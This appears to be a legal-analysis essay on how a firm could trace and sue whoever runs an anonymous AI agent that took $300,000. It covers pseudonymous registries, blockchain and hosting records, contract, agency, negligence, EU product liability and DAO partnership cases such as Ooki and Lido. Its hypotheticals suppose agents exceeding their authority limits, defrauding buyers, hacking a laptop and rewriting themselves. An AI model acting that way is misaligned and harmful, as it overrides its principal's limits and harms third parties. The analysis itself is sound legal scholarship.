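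Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) try to reconcile tracing with privacy. Their proposal, which came out of a workshop of 25 specialists, uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. "Pairwise" normally means that a user shows a different identifier to each counterparty, so counterparties can't combine their records. An independent registry would record which principal stands behind each identifier, much as a vehicle office records who owns each license plate. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow and release it only through due process of law, if the agent caused harm.

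Pairwise identifiers seem the best compromise of the four for ordinary commerce. A verifiable LEI names the company before the deal. Under Chan and colleagues' plan, the company running the agent can usually look up the user. ERC-8004 doesn't guarantee that anyone knows who is behind the agent. With pairwise identifiers the registry always knows, but customers don't find out unless something goes wrong. A cheated customer therefore can't easily tell whether the same agent cheated others, so the registry has to watch for patterns. It also has to check identities carefully at enrollment and still exist when a court asks for them. Hadfield and colleagues would begin with voluntary adoption, and counterparties could ignore identity altogether. People who want to hide could choose not to enroll, which is why others argue for requiring a named human.

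### Records left by money and machines

When nobody has left a deliberate record, an investigator can look at how the agent got its money and computing power. On a blockchain, anyone can see where a wallet's money came from. Sending a payment on Ethereum requires a fee, so a new wallet usually needs a first deposit, and the source of that deposit is often a good clue.

But the sender is only another address. Some services pool many people's deposits and pay them out in a way that hides who deposited what. Others move money between blockchains, and some applications pay the fees for their users. The ledger can also mislead, because anyone can send money to a wallet without permission. Someone who wanted to frame a competitor could fund K from a wallet that people associate with that competitor.

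Exchanges, which trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, are the most likely place to find a legal name. Anti-money-laundering laws in most major economies require them to check customers' identities, so an exchange that received K's money probably has a name, a copy of an identity document and a bank account number. It will usually release these records only to the authorities or under a court order. The search fails if the exchange is in an uncooperative country, or if the customer used a stolen identity or paid someone else to open the account. It also fails if the money never reaches an exchange. An agent that earns and spends only cryptocurrency may never need an exchange, and Hadfield and colleagues describe cryptocurrency as lacking an identity layer.

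Computing leaves records too. A hosting company usually knows which account rented a server, how the customer paid and which internet addresses connected to it. A company that sells access to a model may have the prompts as well, which could show whether a human ordered the fraud. Each company whose models the Rathbun operator used might still have had billing details. These records are unavailable if the operator runs a freely available model on a home computer or uses one of the services that take cryptocurrency and require no account. Hosts also delete logs, so the firm should ask early. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to provide more than a basic ID before renting AI chips, which would make it easier to trace an agent to a person.

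### Tracing K with and without a delegation chain

Suppose first that K came with a delegation chain. A supply company, identified by a verifiable LEI, authorized a sales agent until the end of December, and that agent authorized K to sign sales contracts of up to $50,000 each. When the goods don't arrive, the firm takes out its copy of the chain, checks each signature, looks up the company's identifier, and finds its registered name and address within minutes.

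But the chain that identifies the company as K's principal also records K's limit, and the firm's $300,000 contract is six times that limit. The company will say that it never authorized the sale, and the firm will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed otherwise, because the limit was in the file that K presented.

The result might change if K had split the sale into six contracts of $50,000. Each would pass the check, although the company may have meant to risk only $50,000 in total. *Provable Authority* proposes a running total to prevent this. Before each transaction, the system would deduct the amount from both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit, then issue a single-use credential. If the overall limit were $100,000, the third contract would not go through.

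Now suppose that K offered no proof of who was behind it. The firm finds K in the ERC-8004 registry, but the listed owner is K's own address, and the file contains only a name, a picture and a web domain. The domain's registrar may know who paid for it. K's first deposit came from a wallet that had received money from an exchange. The missing $260,000 left in several payments, one of which reached a different exchange. A hosting company ran the server at K's web address.

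The firm can therefore ask the registrar, two exchanges and the host who the operator is. In the United States, it could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena all four. If each independently had a 30% chance of producing a real name, the firm would have a 76% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.7⁴). The real figure is probably lower because the chances are not independent. A careless operator leaves traces in all four places, while a careful one may leave none by paying for the domain and server in cryptocurrency and using borrowed exchange accounts.

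Any name the firm obtains also needs checking. The person who made the first deposit may have sold the wallet since, and the person who received part of the $260,000 may be an innocent supplier. The same name from the registrar, the host and an exchange is much better evidence than one deposit. If none of them provides a name, the firm still can't conclude that K has no owner.

### If the cryptography breaks

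All of this assumes that only someone with the private key could have made K's signature. Anthropic and OpenAI say the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026 have always existed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Since they named no algorithm, the public doesn't know whether K's signatures are affected. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

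If Ethereum's signature method did break, a wallet that has never signed anything would be somewhat safer than K's, because its address reveals only a hash of its public key. K has already signed, so its public key is available to anyone with the contract or the payment records. An attacker could use that key to empty K's wallet or to sign a new contract backdated to last year.

The old contract would still pass the mathematical check, but so would the forgery. To rely on the contract's signature, the firm would have to prove that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. The payments are easy to date because many independent computers recorded them at the time. But the contract may be only a file on the firm's own computer, and since the firm benefits from it, a defendant could accuse the firm of forging it.

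The firm can protect itself by recording the contract's hash now, on a public ledger or with a timestamping service. This would show that the signed contract existed by that date, as long as the hash function and the timestamp remain reliable. It wouldn't entirely settle the matter, because if the flaw has always existed, someone may have found it years ago and kept quiet. But a court would probably want a reason to believe that anyone with such a valuable secret would have used it on a $300,000 supply contract.

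Replacing the key is harder for K than for a company. A company whose key is no longer safe can prove its identity again to a certificate authority, which will then vouch for a new key. K can only name a new key in a message signed with the old one. Once others can calculate the old key, they can sign such a message too, and nobody could tell which new key was K's.

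## Who pays under existing law if no one admits to running the agent?

If the firm can find the person K was trading for, that person probably owes the firm the full $300,000. If it can't, existing law gives it only weak claims against the businesses that supplied the model, the agent software, the server and the wallet. A supplier usually has to pay only if it was careless, sold something defective or knowingly helped a fraud. The rules on carelessness and defects mostly compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but the firm has lost only money.

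### The person who launched or used the agent

The launcher is whoever put K's agent online, and the user is whoever told it what to do. They are often the same person. If they aren't, the firm's contract is normally with the one the agent was trading for.

A contract claim is the firm's best route because the firm doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or dishonest. It has to prove that a contract existed, that the contract binds the person it is suing, that the goods never came, and how much it lost. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) helps with the first point, because it allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or read its terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A launcher therefore can't escape the contract just because they never saw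 it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes the view that the Act covers purchases by today's AI agents.

But a contract still has to bind someone. The Act's commentary and the federal E-SIGN Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, both require a transaction to involve at least two persons. The firm also has to attribute K's signature to that other person. If the launcher is hiding, the firm has a contract with someone it can't name. If K has no owner at all, there may be no contract, because the firm was the only person in the deal.

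Under the commentary to the 1999 Act, the user of a tool is responsible because a tool has no will of its own. The commentary adds that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A launcher might use that remark to argue that K's agent was no longer a mere tool. The argument seems weak, since nothing in the commentary suggests that the user would then stop being responsible, and someone who keeps the profits from an agent's deals will have trouble avoiding liability for the losses.

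If the launcher has died, the firm can claim against the estate, but the deadline is often short and may pass before anyone learns whose agent it was. If K traded for a DAO, a court might let the firm sue the token holders jointly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can now create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts. If the launcher started only an ancestor of K's agent, the firm would have to prove every link from that ancestor to K.

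### Why agency law doesn't fill the space

If the broker were human, agency law would make her employer liable for her promise, but agency law doesn't fit K. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency requires two legal persons and is a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The test for actual authority also assumes that the agent has a mind, because it asks what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted when the agent acted. The law enforces a human agent's duties through remedies against the agent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but those remedies are useless against a program.

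A related doctrine, vicarious liability, makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The law firm Clifford Chance argues in *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* that this doctrine doesn't work for autonomous agents, because it requires a human who is primarily responsible for the harm. Baker McKenzie, by contrast, expects courts to draw on agency principles to hold the people and companies behind an agent liable.

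This disagreement matters little for the firm's contract claim, because the 1999 Act treats the agent as its user's tool and requires no employee as an intermediary. The disagreement matters more to strangers. If a human employee wrecks a stranger's computer while doing her job, her employer pays even if the employer was not at fault. If an AI agent does the same damage and the law treats it as a tool, its user normally pays only if the user was careless. The tool theory can therefore leave a stranger worse off than if a human employee had done the work.

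The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

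Suppose the firm finds the launcher, who says the agent decided by itself to keep the money. The statute bars that defense. In a negligence case, however, the launcher could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a sales agent behaving this way. This is nearly the same argument, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line. The statute also removes a defense without creating a new claim, so it doesn't help the firm until the firm has identified a defendant.

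### Negligence by the model developer or the software seller

The firm has no contract with the company that trained K's model or the company that sold the agent software. To win a negligence claim, it would have to prove that one of them owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss that was not too remote. It would first have to establish which model and software K's agent ran on, and a signature doesn't reveal either.

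American courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable when they decide whether the company had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the loss was too remote. A developer will argue that it couldn't have foreseen this agent taking this firm's money. LawAI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* replies that developers have partly chosen this unpredictability by putting accuracy and efficiency ahead of making their systems understandable. It proposes that courts use clear categories that favor victims to decide duty, and reserve detailed analysis of the facts for breach and remoteness so that liability doesn't become unlimited.

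This is a good reply when an agent has physically hurt someone, which is the only kind of case the proposal covers. The firm's loss is purely financial, and American courts usually don't let strangers recover such losses in negligence, partly because a single mistake can cost an enormous number of people money. The firm would probably lose on this point before the court considered foreseeability.

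The launcher's absence also makes it hard to show what went wrong. The launcher may have told the agent to cheat, a hacker may have hijacked it, or the model may have cheated without being told to. Only the last clearly suggests that the developer is responsible, and the instructions that would show what happened may be on the launcher's own machine.

In the abstract that Solum posted, Adrian McCullagh finds that developers and deployers of a hijacked agent are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct contributed to the risk, particularly through inadequate security or failures of control. A hacker's crime may break the chain of causation between the developer's or deployer's mistake and the loss. Victims of unexplained accidents can sometimes use *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness when the defendant had exclusive control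 of the thing that caused the harm. McCullagh thinks hacking undermines this inference because it is hard to show that anyone had exclusive control.

The software seller is a slightly better target than the model developer because it decides whether the agent has a spending limit or must ask a human before signing a large contract. If it advertised the software as a way to take customers' money anonymously, the firm could accuse it of knowingly assisting a fraud, and the bar on recovering financial losses generally doesn't protect someone who does that. But knowledge is hard to prove, and an ordinary seller of business software won't have known anything about K.

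### Product liability and the EU's new rules

Under product liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But in the United States, product liability, like negligence, generally excludes purely financial losses, which is a problem for the firm. Courts there also disagree about whether software is a product. In India, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the statutory definition of a product refers to goods and substances, and no one has yet interpreted it to include software.

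The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. An agent that was already trading before the 2026 date would probably fall under the old rules, though a substantial modification can make it a new product in law.

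The firm can't use the new directive whatever the date, because only natural persons have a right to compensation under it. The directive also covers only death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for work, so it excludes purely financial loss.

Suppose instead that a company puts K's agent software on the European market in January 2027, and the agent later breaks into a retired teacher's laptop and destroys her family photos, which cost €2,000 to recover. She must prove that the software was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Software is defective if it lacks the safety the public can expect. If the manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that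 a defect is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The missing launcher hurts her much less than it hurts the firm. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act contributed to the damage. If a defect in the model made the agent unsafe, she can collect the whole sum from either the software company or the model developer, and they can settle the split between themselves afterward. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If she can't identify any responsible business in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable itself if it doesn't do so within one month. K's customers would benefit from a similar rule for anonymous agents, but the directive's rule covers only products.

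She could still lose if the court finds that the agent wasn't defective. Clifford Chance says the EU's approach falls short when an agent that isn't defective causes harm while operating independently. An agent that does what a burglar tells it to might be an example, although she could argue that the public expects commercial agents to refuse to break into laptops. Even if the agent was defective, its manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defense. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue developers by presuming fault in some cases.

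A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability. But if an agent rewrites itself, no natural or legal person has modified it. The original manufacturer will argue that the defect arose later and beyond its control. The better reading is probably that the manufacturer remains liable if it sold an agent designed to change itself, because the directive's preamble holds manufacturers responsible for that kind of unexpected behavior, but no court has yet had a chance to decide.

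### Open-weight models

A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. This removes most of what the victim relied on in the previous example. The developer has no customer account for the launcher and no record of the instructions. It can publish a safer version but can't install it on K's machine. Anyone with the right skills can also train the safeguards out of the model, and whoever does so may be as anonymous as K.

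The EU directive exempts free and open-source software if its supplier developed or provided it outside a commercial activity. Simply posting such software on a public repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving security or compatibility.

Many open-weight models fall between these descriptions. A university that publishes a small model for research would usually be exempt. A company that gives away a large model to attract customers to its paid services looks commercial, but the directive doesn't mention that arrangement. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that users may freely change and redistribute. Some developers release a model's parameters under restrictive licenses and keep the training code private, so a victim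 could argue that their models don't qualify for the exemption.

If a business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, it is liable for the model's defects. The retired teacher could still sue the seller of a commercial agent that used a free model. If the launcher assembled the agent at home from free parts, she has nobody she can sue. The launcher might count as a manufacturer if the agent was doing business, because the directive's definition includes a person who develops a product for their own use, but she can't find the launcher.

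The remaining argument is that publishing the model was itself negligent, because developers know that some people will remove the safeguards and publication can't be reversed. But a general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and courts are reluctant to make the supplier of something useful pay for a stranger's crime. The argument would be more persuasive if the developer's own tests had shown that the model readily defrauds people once its safeguards are removed. Even then, it would hardly help the firm, because a negligence claim against an open-weight developer faces the same bar on purely financial losses.

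### The computing host and the wallet provider

A hosting company that rents out servers has usually done nothing wrong by renting one to whoever launched K. The EU directive excludes services as such, except for a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions and that is within the control of the product's manufacturer. A general-purpose server is seldom within the manufacturer's control. To win a negligence claim against the host, the firm would have to show that the host had a duty to protect strangers from its customers, which American courts rarely recognize.

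The host's legal position changes once it knows what the agent is doing. Suppose the firm sends the host the contract and the payment records, and the host leaves the server running. If the agent then takes $100,000 from a second victim, that victim can argue that the host knowingly helped. The firm can't make that argument about its own loss, because the money was gone before the host knew what the agent was doing. Writing to the host is still worthwhile, since it may stop the agent.

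Some wallet providers supply only software, and the customer alone holds the private key. If K's wallet is of this kind, the provider couldn't have stopped the payments, and the firm would have little basis for suing it. Other providers, including many exchanges, keep their customers' keys and can block a transfer, though an agent that controls its own key doesn't need one of these. To recover from a provider that keeps the keys, the firm would usually have to prove that the provider knew about the fraud and assisted in it, because the provider's ordinary duties are to its customers.

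California's statute is unlikely to help against either company. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI, and renting out a server or storing a key doesn't obviously count as any of those.

### Criminal law needs a guilty mind

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to deceive. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that an AI agent has neither the capacity to act nor a mind under current law. He cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot of his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II and received encouragement. A human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but the judge did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

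If K's launcher ordered the fraud, the launcher is guilty and the agent was only the instrument. If the launcher gave an honest instruction and the agent cheated on its own, there may be no guilty mind. A prosecutor who can't find the launcher can't tell which happened. Krook proposes holding users strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This would make it easier to convict a launcher whom the police had found, but it wouldn't help them find one.

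### Does the law leave a gap?

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They reject legal personality for AI but think it simplistic to call AI a mere tool. They would vary the liability rule with how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, from ordinary fault liability to strict liability to a ban. McCullagh agrees that AI systems can't bear responsibility themselves.

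Others think this leaves nobody responsible for some harms. Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers can't fairly be held responsible for learning machines whose behavior they don't control or foresee. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that an AI system's independence hides the human choices behind it. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that nobody is sure who is liable when an agent breaks into a company without being told to.

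The case of K suggests that people use "gap" for two different problems. The first is that the person who owes the money can't be found. If the launcher is hiding, the launcher owes the firm $300,000 under existing law, but the firm can't collect. A pedestrian injured by an unidentified driver can't collect either, and few people would conclude that traffic law has a gap. The firm needs a better way of finding people. The second problem is uncertainty about what the law requires. In the incidents that Stan describes, everyone soon knew which companies had built the agents, but it was unclear what those companies owed.

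If K is ownerless, Allen and Gamper's principle has no obvious person to apply to. It identifies the kind of defendant to look for but can't guarantee that one exists. The law then has to leave the loss with the firm or make a supplier pay even though it was not at fault. McCullagh insists on human or corporate liability, but he comes close to the critics here because he thinks current law assigns too little of it. He concludes that existing doctrines leave victims of hacked AI systems without an adequate remedy, and he supports considering strict liability by statute or compulsory insurance.

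Whether suppliers should pay depends partly on whether the victim chose to deal with the agent or its operator. Suppliers earn money from agents and can spread the cost of accidents over many customers. But if a model developer had to refund every buyer whom an anonymous agent cheated, it would be guaranteeing contracts it had never seen, and buyers would have less reason to check whom they were paying. The firm could have asked for a named seller or paid only on delivery. The teacher whose laptop K's agent broke into never chose to deal with K and had no such chance to protect herself. The case for making suppliers pay even when they are not at fault is therefore much stronger for her than for the firm, and the EU directive already partly provides for it.

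## Could the agent count as an unincorporated association, as some DAOs have?

The agent could count as one if at least two people jointly control it. The firm could then sue those people under the group's name and might be able to collect the whole debt from any one of them. American judges have applied this reasoning to DAOs, but all of those DAOs had people behind them, and the reasoning fails if K's agent has none.

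### How the law treats groups that never incorporated

A group of people who work together can be sued even if they never formed a company. California's statute, as quoted in the National Law Review, defines an unincorporated association as a group of "two or more persons joined by mutual consent for common lawful purpose". The group doesn't have to seek a profit, so a chess club qualifies. If the club doesn't pay its rent, the landlord can sue it without naming its members.

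A general partnership is an unincorporated group that runs a business. Under the California test set out in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (Chhabria, 2024), two or more persons form a partnership if they carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they don't intend to form one. Two friends who buy a food truck and run it together are therefore partners, even if they never sign anything. An agreement to share profits is evidence of a partnership but isn't required, and each partner needs only a share in managing the business, not the final say.

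Partners are personally liable for the business's debts. A company's shareholders normally risk only what they invested, but someone had to register the company to get them that protection, and creditors can tell from the registration that the owners' own money is out of reach. Partners give creditors no such warning, though they control the business and stand to profit from it. Their liability is "joint and several", so a creditor that has exhausted the partnership's assets can generally demand the rest of the debt from any one partner, who then has to recover the other partners' shares from them.

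Members of a nonprofit group face less risk than partners do. A member of a chess club, for example, doesn't ordinarily owe the club's rent just because she belongs. The firm would therefore much rather show that K's agent is the business of a partnership. It could sue an association, but a partnership would also let it reach the partners' savings.

### Ooki DAO, which never came to court

Ooki DAO began as a company, bZeroX LLC. From 2019 it ran software on Ethereum that let anyone with a wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. It held "administrator keys", which let it change the software, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO whose members voted with tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, sued the DAO in September 2022 and argued that its founders had meant to make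 the business "enforcement proof".

The CFTC first had to deliver the court papers to Ooki, which lawyers call service of process. Ooki had no address, so the CFTC put the papers into the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency industry advocacy group, described the box as a pop-up that invited visitors to "Ask us anything, or share your feedback" without indicating who would receive the messages. Orrick (2022), the federal judge in the case, still held that the CFTC had served Ooki on the day it posted the papers.

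Four outside organizations asked Judge Orrick to reconsider. One of them, the DeFi Education Fund, argued that notice had to be likely to reach the token holders who voted, and that notice through a chat box was not. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) reports that Orrick learned the CFTC knew who two of the token holders were and ordered it to serve them as well. He then upheld the electronic service because Ooki had chosen to communicate through the chat box and forum, and because the postings had set off a flurry of discussion on the forum and Ooki's Twitter account, which showed that people involved in Ooki knew about the lawsuit.

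The outside organizations also argued that Ooki was a technology, not an entity. According to another article in the National Law Review, Orrick answered that token holders controlled the software through the administrator keys, and that the CFTC was trying to regulate their conduct, not the software. He found that the CFTC had alleged enough for Ooki to count as an unincorporated association.

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, probably because anyone who defended it would be identifying themselves as a member and might become personally liable for what it had done. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment company Grayscale, gave this explanation in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*.

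In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant who doesn't respond. He fined Ooki $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations: offering illegal trades, acting as a broker without registering, and failing to check customers' identities. He also banned Ooki from trading and ordered it and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name to take the site down.

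The decision doesn't bind other courts because it came from a district court, although the CFTC (2023) called it "precedent-setting". Orrick took the CFTC's well-pleaded allegations as true because the DAO had defaulted, so no trial tested them (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). The CFTC also relied on a federal statute that expressly counts associations as persons, whereas the firm's contract claim would depend on state law. The judgment is against the DAO alone and doesn't order any token holder to pay.

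No public record shows that anyone paid the penalty. A 2024 proposal on another DAO's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, says the order led to "successful takedowns" of Ooki's web infrastructure. But the trading software was on Ethereum, and closing a website doesn't delete a program from a blockchain. When Orrick ruled, the CFTC was still alleging that the platform was operating, and he wrote that removing the site might be the only way to give his injunction any effect. It is unclear whether anyone traded through the software afterward. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* concludes that regulators still face many technical and legal challenges with programs of this kind. A similar order against K might take down its web page without stopping its trading.

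### Sarcuni and Lido, where investors did come to court

Two private lawsuits have gone further toward making individual token holders pay. Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, which are defendants' requests to throw out a case at the start. At that stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win. Neither judge found that a DAO was a partnership.

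*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* concerned the same group as the Ooki case, under its earlier name. Users who had lost cryptocurrency to a hacker sued the DAO and some of its alleged members for negligence. In March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let claims go forward. The court held that the complaint adequately alleged a general partnership, according to *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* by the law firm Patton Sullivan Brodehl.

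The second case concerns Lido, which pools customers' cryptocurrency, uses it to earn fees for validating transactions on Ethereum, and keeps 5% of the earnings. Holders of its token, LDO, vote on how to run it. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of the billion LDO tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued, claiming that Lido should have registered them as securities. One of Lido's three founders lives in Cyprus, another lives in the Cocos Islands, and the third's whereabouts are apparently unknown. Samuels therefore also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens.

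In June 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed Samuels to serve Lido through public postings. One of them, *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*, appeared on Lido's forum. Lido's token holders, who had seen what happened to Ooki, responded differently by voting to give a Delaware company, Dolphin CL, up to 200,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency worth about a dollar a unit) to argue in court that Lido wasn't a legal entity. According to the proposal, this might backfire, because voting to hire a lawyer could make Lido look like a group that can be sued.

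Dolphin argued that Lido was autonomous software that ran without human management. Chhabria rejected this argument in November 2024. The complaint alleged that Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, which Chhabria called "the actions of an entity run by people". Dolphin also pointed out that anyone could run a copy of the software. Chhabria replied that Samuels was suing the people who operated one particular copy.

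He then considered the four investors separately. Chhabria kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development and contributed code. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly had bought $25 million worth and then voted for Lido to sell it more. Chhabria dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures because Samuels had not alleged facts showing that it took part in running Lido or promised to. Samuels had alleged little more than that Robot bought an unknown number of tokens and that Lido valued its expertise. He may ask to bring Robot back if he finds evidence that it did take part or promise to.

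Donoho (2025) reports in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* that a court ruled in September 2025 that the right to move the Lido dispute to private arbitration had lapsed, because the request came after months of litigation. The Ninth Circuit (2025) ruled the same way the next month against Andreessen Horowitz in a similar lawsuit about Compound DAO. No published ruling has yet decided whether Lido is a partnership or, if it is, who the partners are.

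### Is this fair to passive token holders?

Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, objected that under the Lido ruling "any DAO participation (even posting in a forum)" could make members liable for one another's actions (quoted in The Defiant, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*). In DL News, the commentator Van der Heyden called this reaction "overblown" because the order only let the case proceed.

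Jennings overstates the ruling. The investors who remained in the case had done much more than post in a forum, and buying tokens wasn't enough to keep Robot in it. But Chhabria left open the possibility that the evidence would show a broader partnership, perhaps one that includes everyone who holds any LDO. He also noted that the court in San Diego had accepted a broader theory of membership than Samuels's.

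A partnership that broad would be harsh. Samuels held about 0.00001% of the tokens, but as a partner he could have owed all of Lido's debts. Some defendants argued that his purchase had made him a partner and therefore as much to blame as they were. Chhabria rejected the argument because nothing in the complaint suggested that Samuels had helped run the business.

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises a related worry that someone who buys tokens years later could take on "potentially limitless exposure" to old debts. California law reduces this risk because, as Chhabria mentions in a footnote, partners may not be liable for what the partnership did before they joined. They would still be exposed to liability for everything that happened afterward.

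The blog's solution is for the DAO to register as a legal entity that protects its investors. This works well for founders and large investors, who can insist on registration before they put money in, but it does little for someone who bought a few tokens on an exchange and has no power to register the DAO. The best protection for these small holders is a rule that only holders who take a meaningful part in running the business are partners.

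If courts apply that rule only to people who actually vote, a holder who watched K's agent closely and voted to rein it in would risk becoming a partner, while one who ignored it would be safe. A better test is whether a holder had enough votes to change what the agent did, even if they didn't use them. Samuels's theory comes close to this, because it defines Lido's partners as those with the capacity to participate meaningfully.

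### Statutes that give a DAO a legal form

Wyoming has two statutes that let a DAO's members avoid becoming partners by accident. Since 2021 a DAO has been able to register there as a limited liability company, which needs only one member. The state's Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, in force since July 2024, covers groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. Such an association can carry on a business and pay members reasonable compensation for their work, but it can't distribute its profits to them as dividends. Under both statutes the DAO is a legal person separate from its members, who don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it.

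The 100-member threshold applies to persons, not wallets, so one person with a hundred wallets could make a vote look well attended but would still count as one member.

Registration would make it easier for the firm to sue but would usually limit what it could recover. If a Wyoming limited liability company owned K's agent, the firm would have a defendant with a name and an official address for court papers. It could collect the $40,000 in K's wallet and anything else the company owned, but normally not the members' savings. A general partnership has no such address, but if the firm found one solvent partner, it could recover everything. Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* stresses that general partnerships offer no liability protection, which is a strong reason for honest groups to register. People who run an agent to cheat customers would rather stay hidden than get that protection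 by putting their business on a public register.

### Five token holders, one, or none

The partnership theory works best if K's agent belongs to several people. If five people each held a fifth of the tokens, voted on what the agent sells, shared its profits, and controlled a key that could stop it, they would be carrying on a business for profit as co-owners. A court would probably treat them as partners. The firm could take the $40,000 from K's wallet and demand the remaining $260,000 from whichever partner it found first. That partner could then ask each of the other four for $52,000.

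The five are unlikely to escape liability by arguing that an association needs a lawful purpose and theirs was fraud. The CFTC accused Ooki of running an illegal business, and Orrick still treated it as an association. Besides, people who jointly plan a fraud are liable for it whether or not they form an association.

They would have a better defense if they could vote but held no key, like the token holders in the Spore.fun experiment. Ooki's token holders controlled the administrator keys, and Orrick relied on that. Five people who could choose K's products but couldn't stop a sale would argue that they never controlled its conduct. But the partnership test depends on who carries on the business, so choosing the products and taking the profits might still satisfy it. No court has decided such a case.

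The theory also applies to some agents that appear abandoned, because a DAO's members keep their votes even if they stop voting. Two people who kept their share of the profits from K's agent and could have stopped it at any time would have trouble arguing that they had left the business. The firm's claim would be weaker if they had lost their keys, because they could no longer vote or collect anything.

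The theory doesn't cover everyone who invested in technology that K's agent uses. Chhabria discusses *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, in which buyers of fraudulent tokens couldn't identify the issuers, so they sued the developers and investors behind the exchange where they had bought the tokens. The buyers lost, and the court in New York compared their claim to suing the New York Stock Exchange over a fraud by a listed company. If K's agent runs on free software whose development is funded by selling tokens, holding those tokens doesn't by itself make someone K's partner.

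If only one person is behind K, there is no association or partnership, because both require at least two. The firm doesn't need either, because a person who runs a business alone owes its debts personally. She can't claim that the agent is her partner and owes half, because a program isn't a legal person. A company can be a partner, as Chhabria notes, so if she owned the agent jointly with a company she had set up, the two could be partners, and the firm could sue both.

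This case would be hard to tell from the previous one, because five wallets that vote on K's decisions may belong to five people or to one. The firm might have to sue before it knew which. The distinction matters less because the firm can collect the whole $260,000 from one solvent person whether she is a sole owner or a partner.

The theory fails if no person holds the tokens or the keys. K's agent might control all the votes itself, or fifty agents might vote among themselves, keep a treasury and hire one another. They would look much like Lido from the outside, but there would be no persons to join by mutual consent or to own a business together, so Dolphin's argument that Lido was only software would be true of them. A registered company that lost its last human member would pose a different problem, because it might still exist as a legal person.

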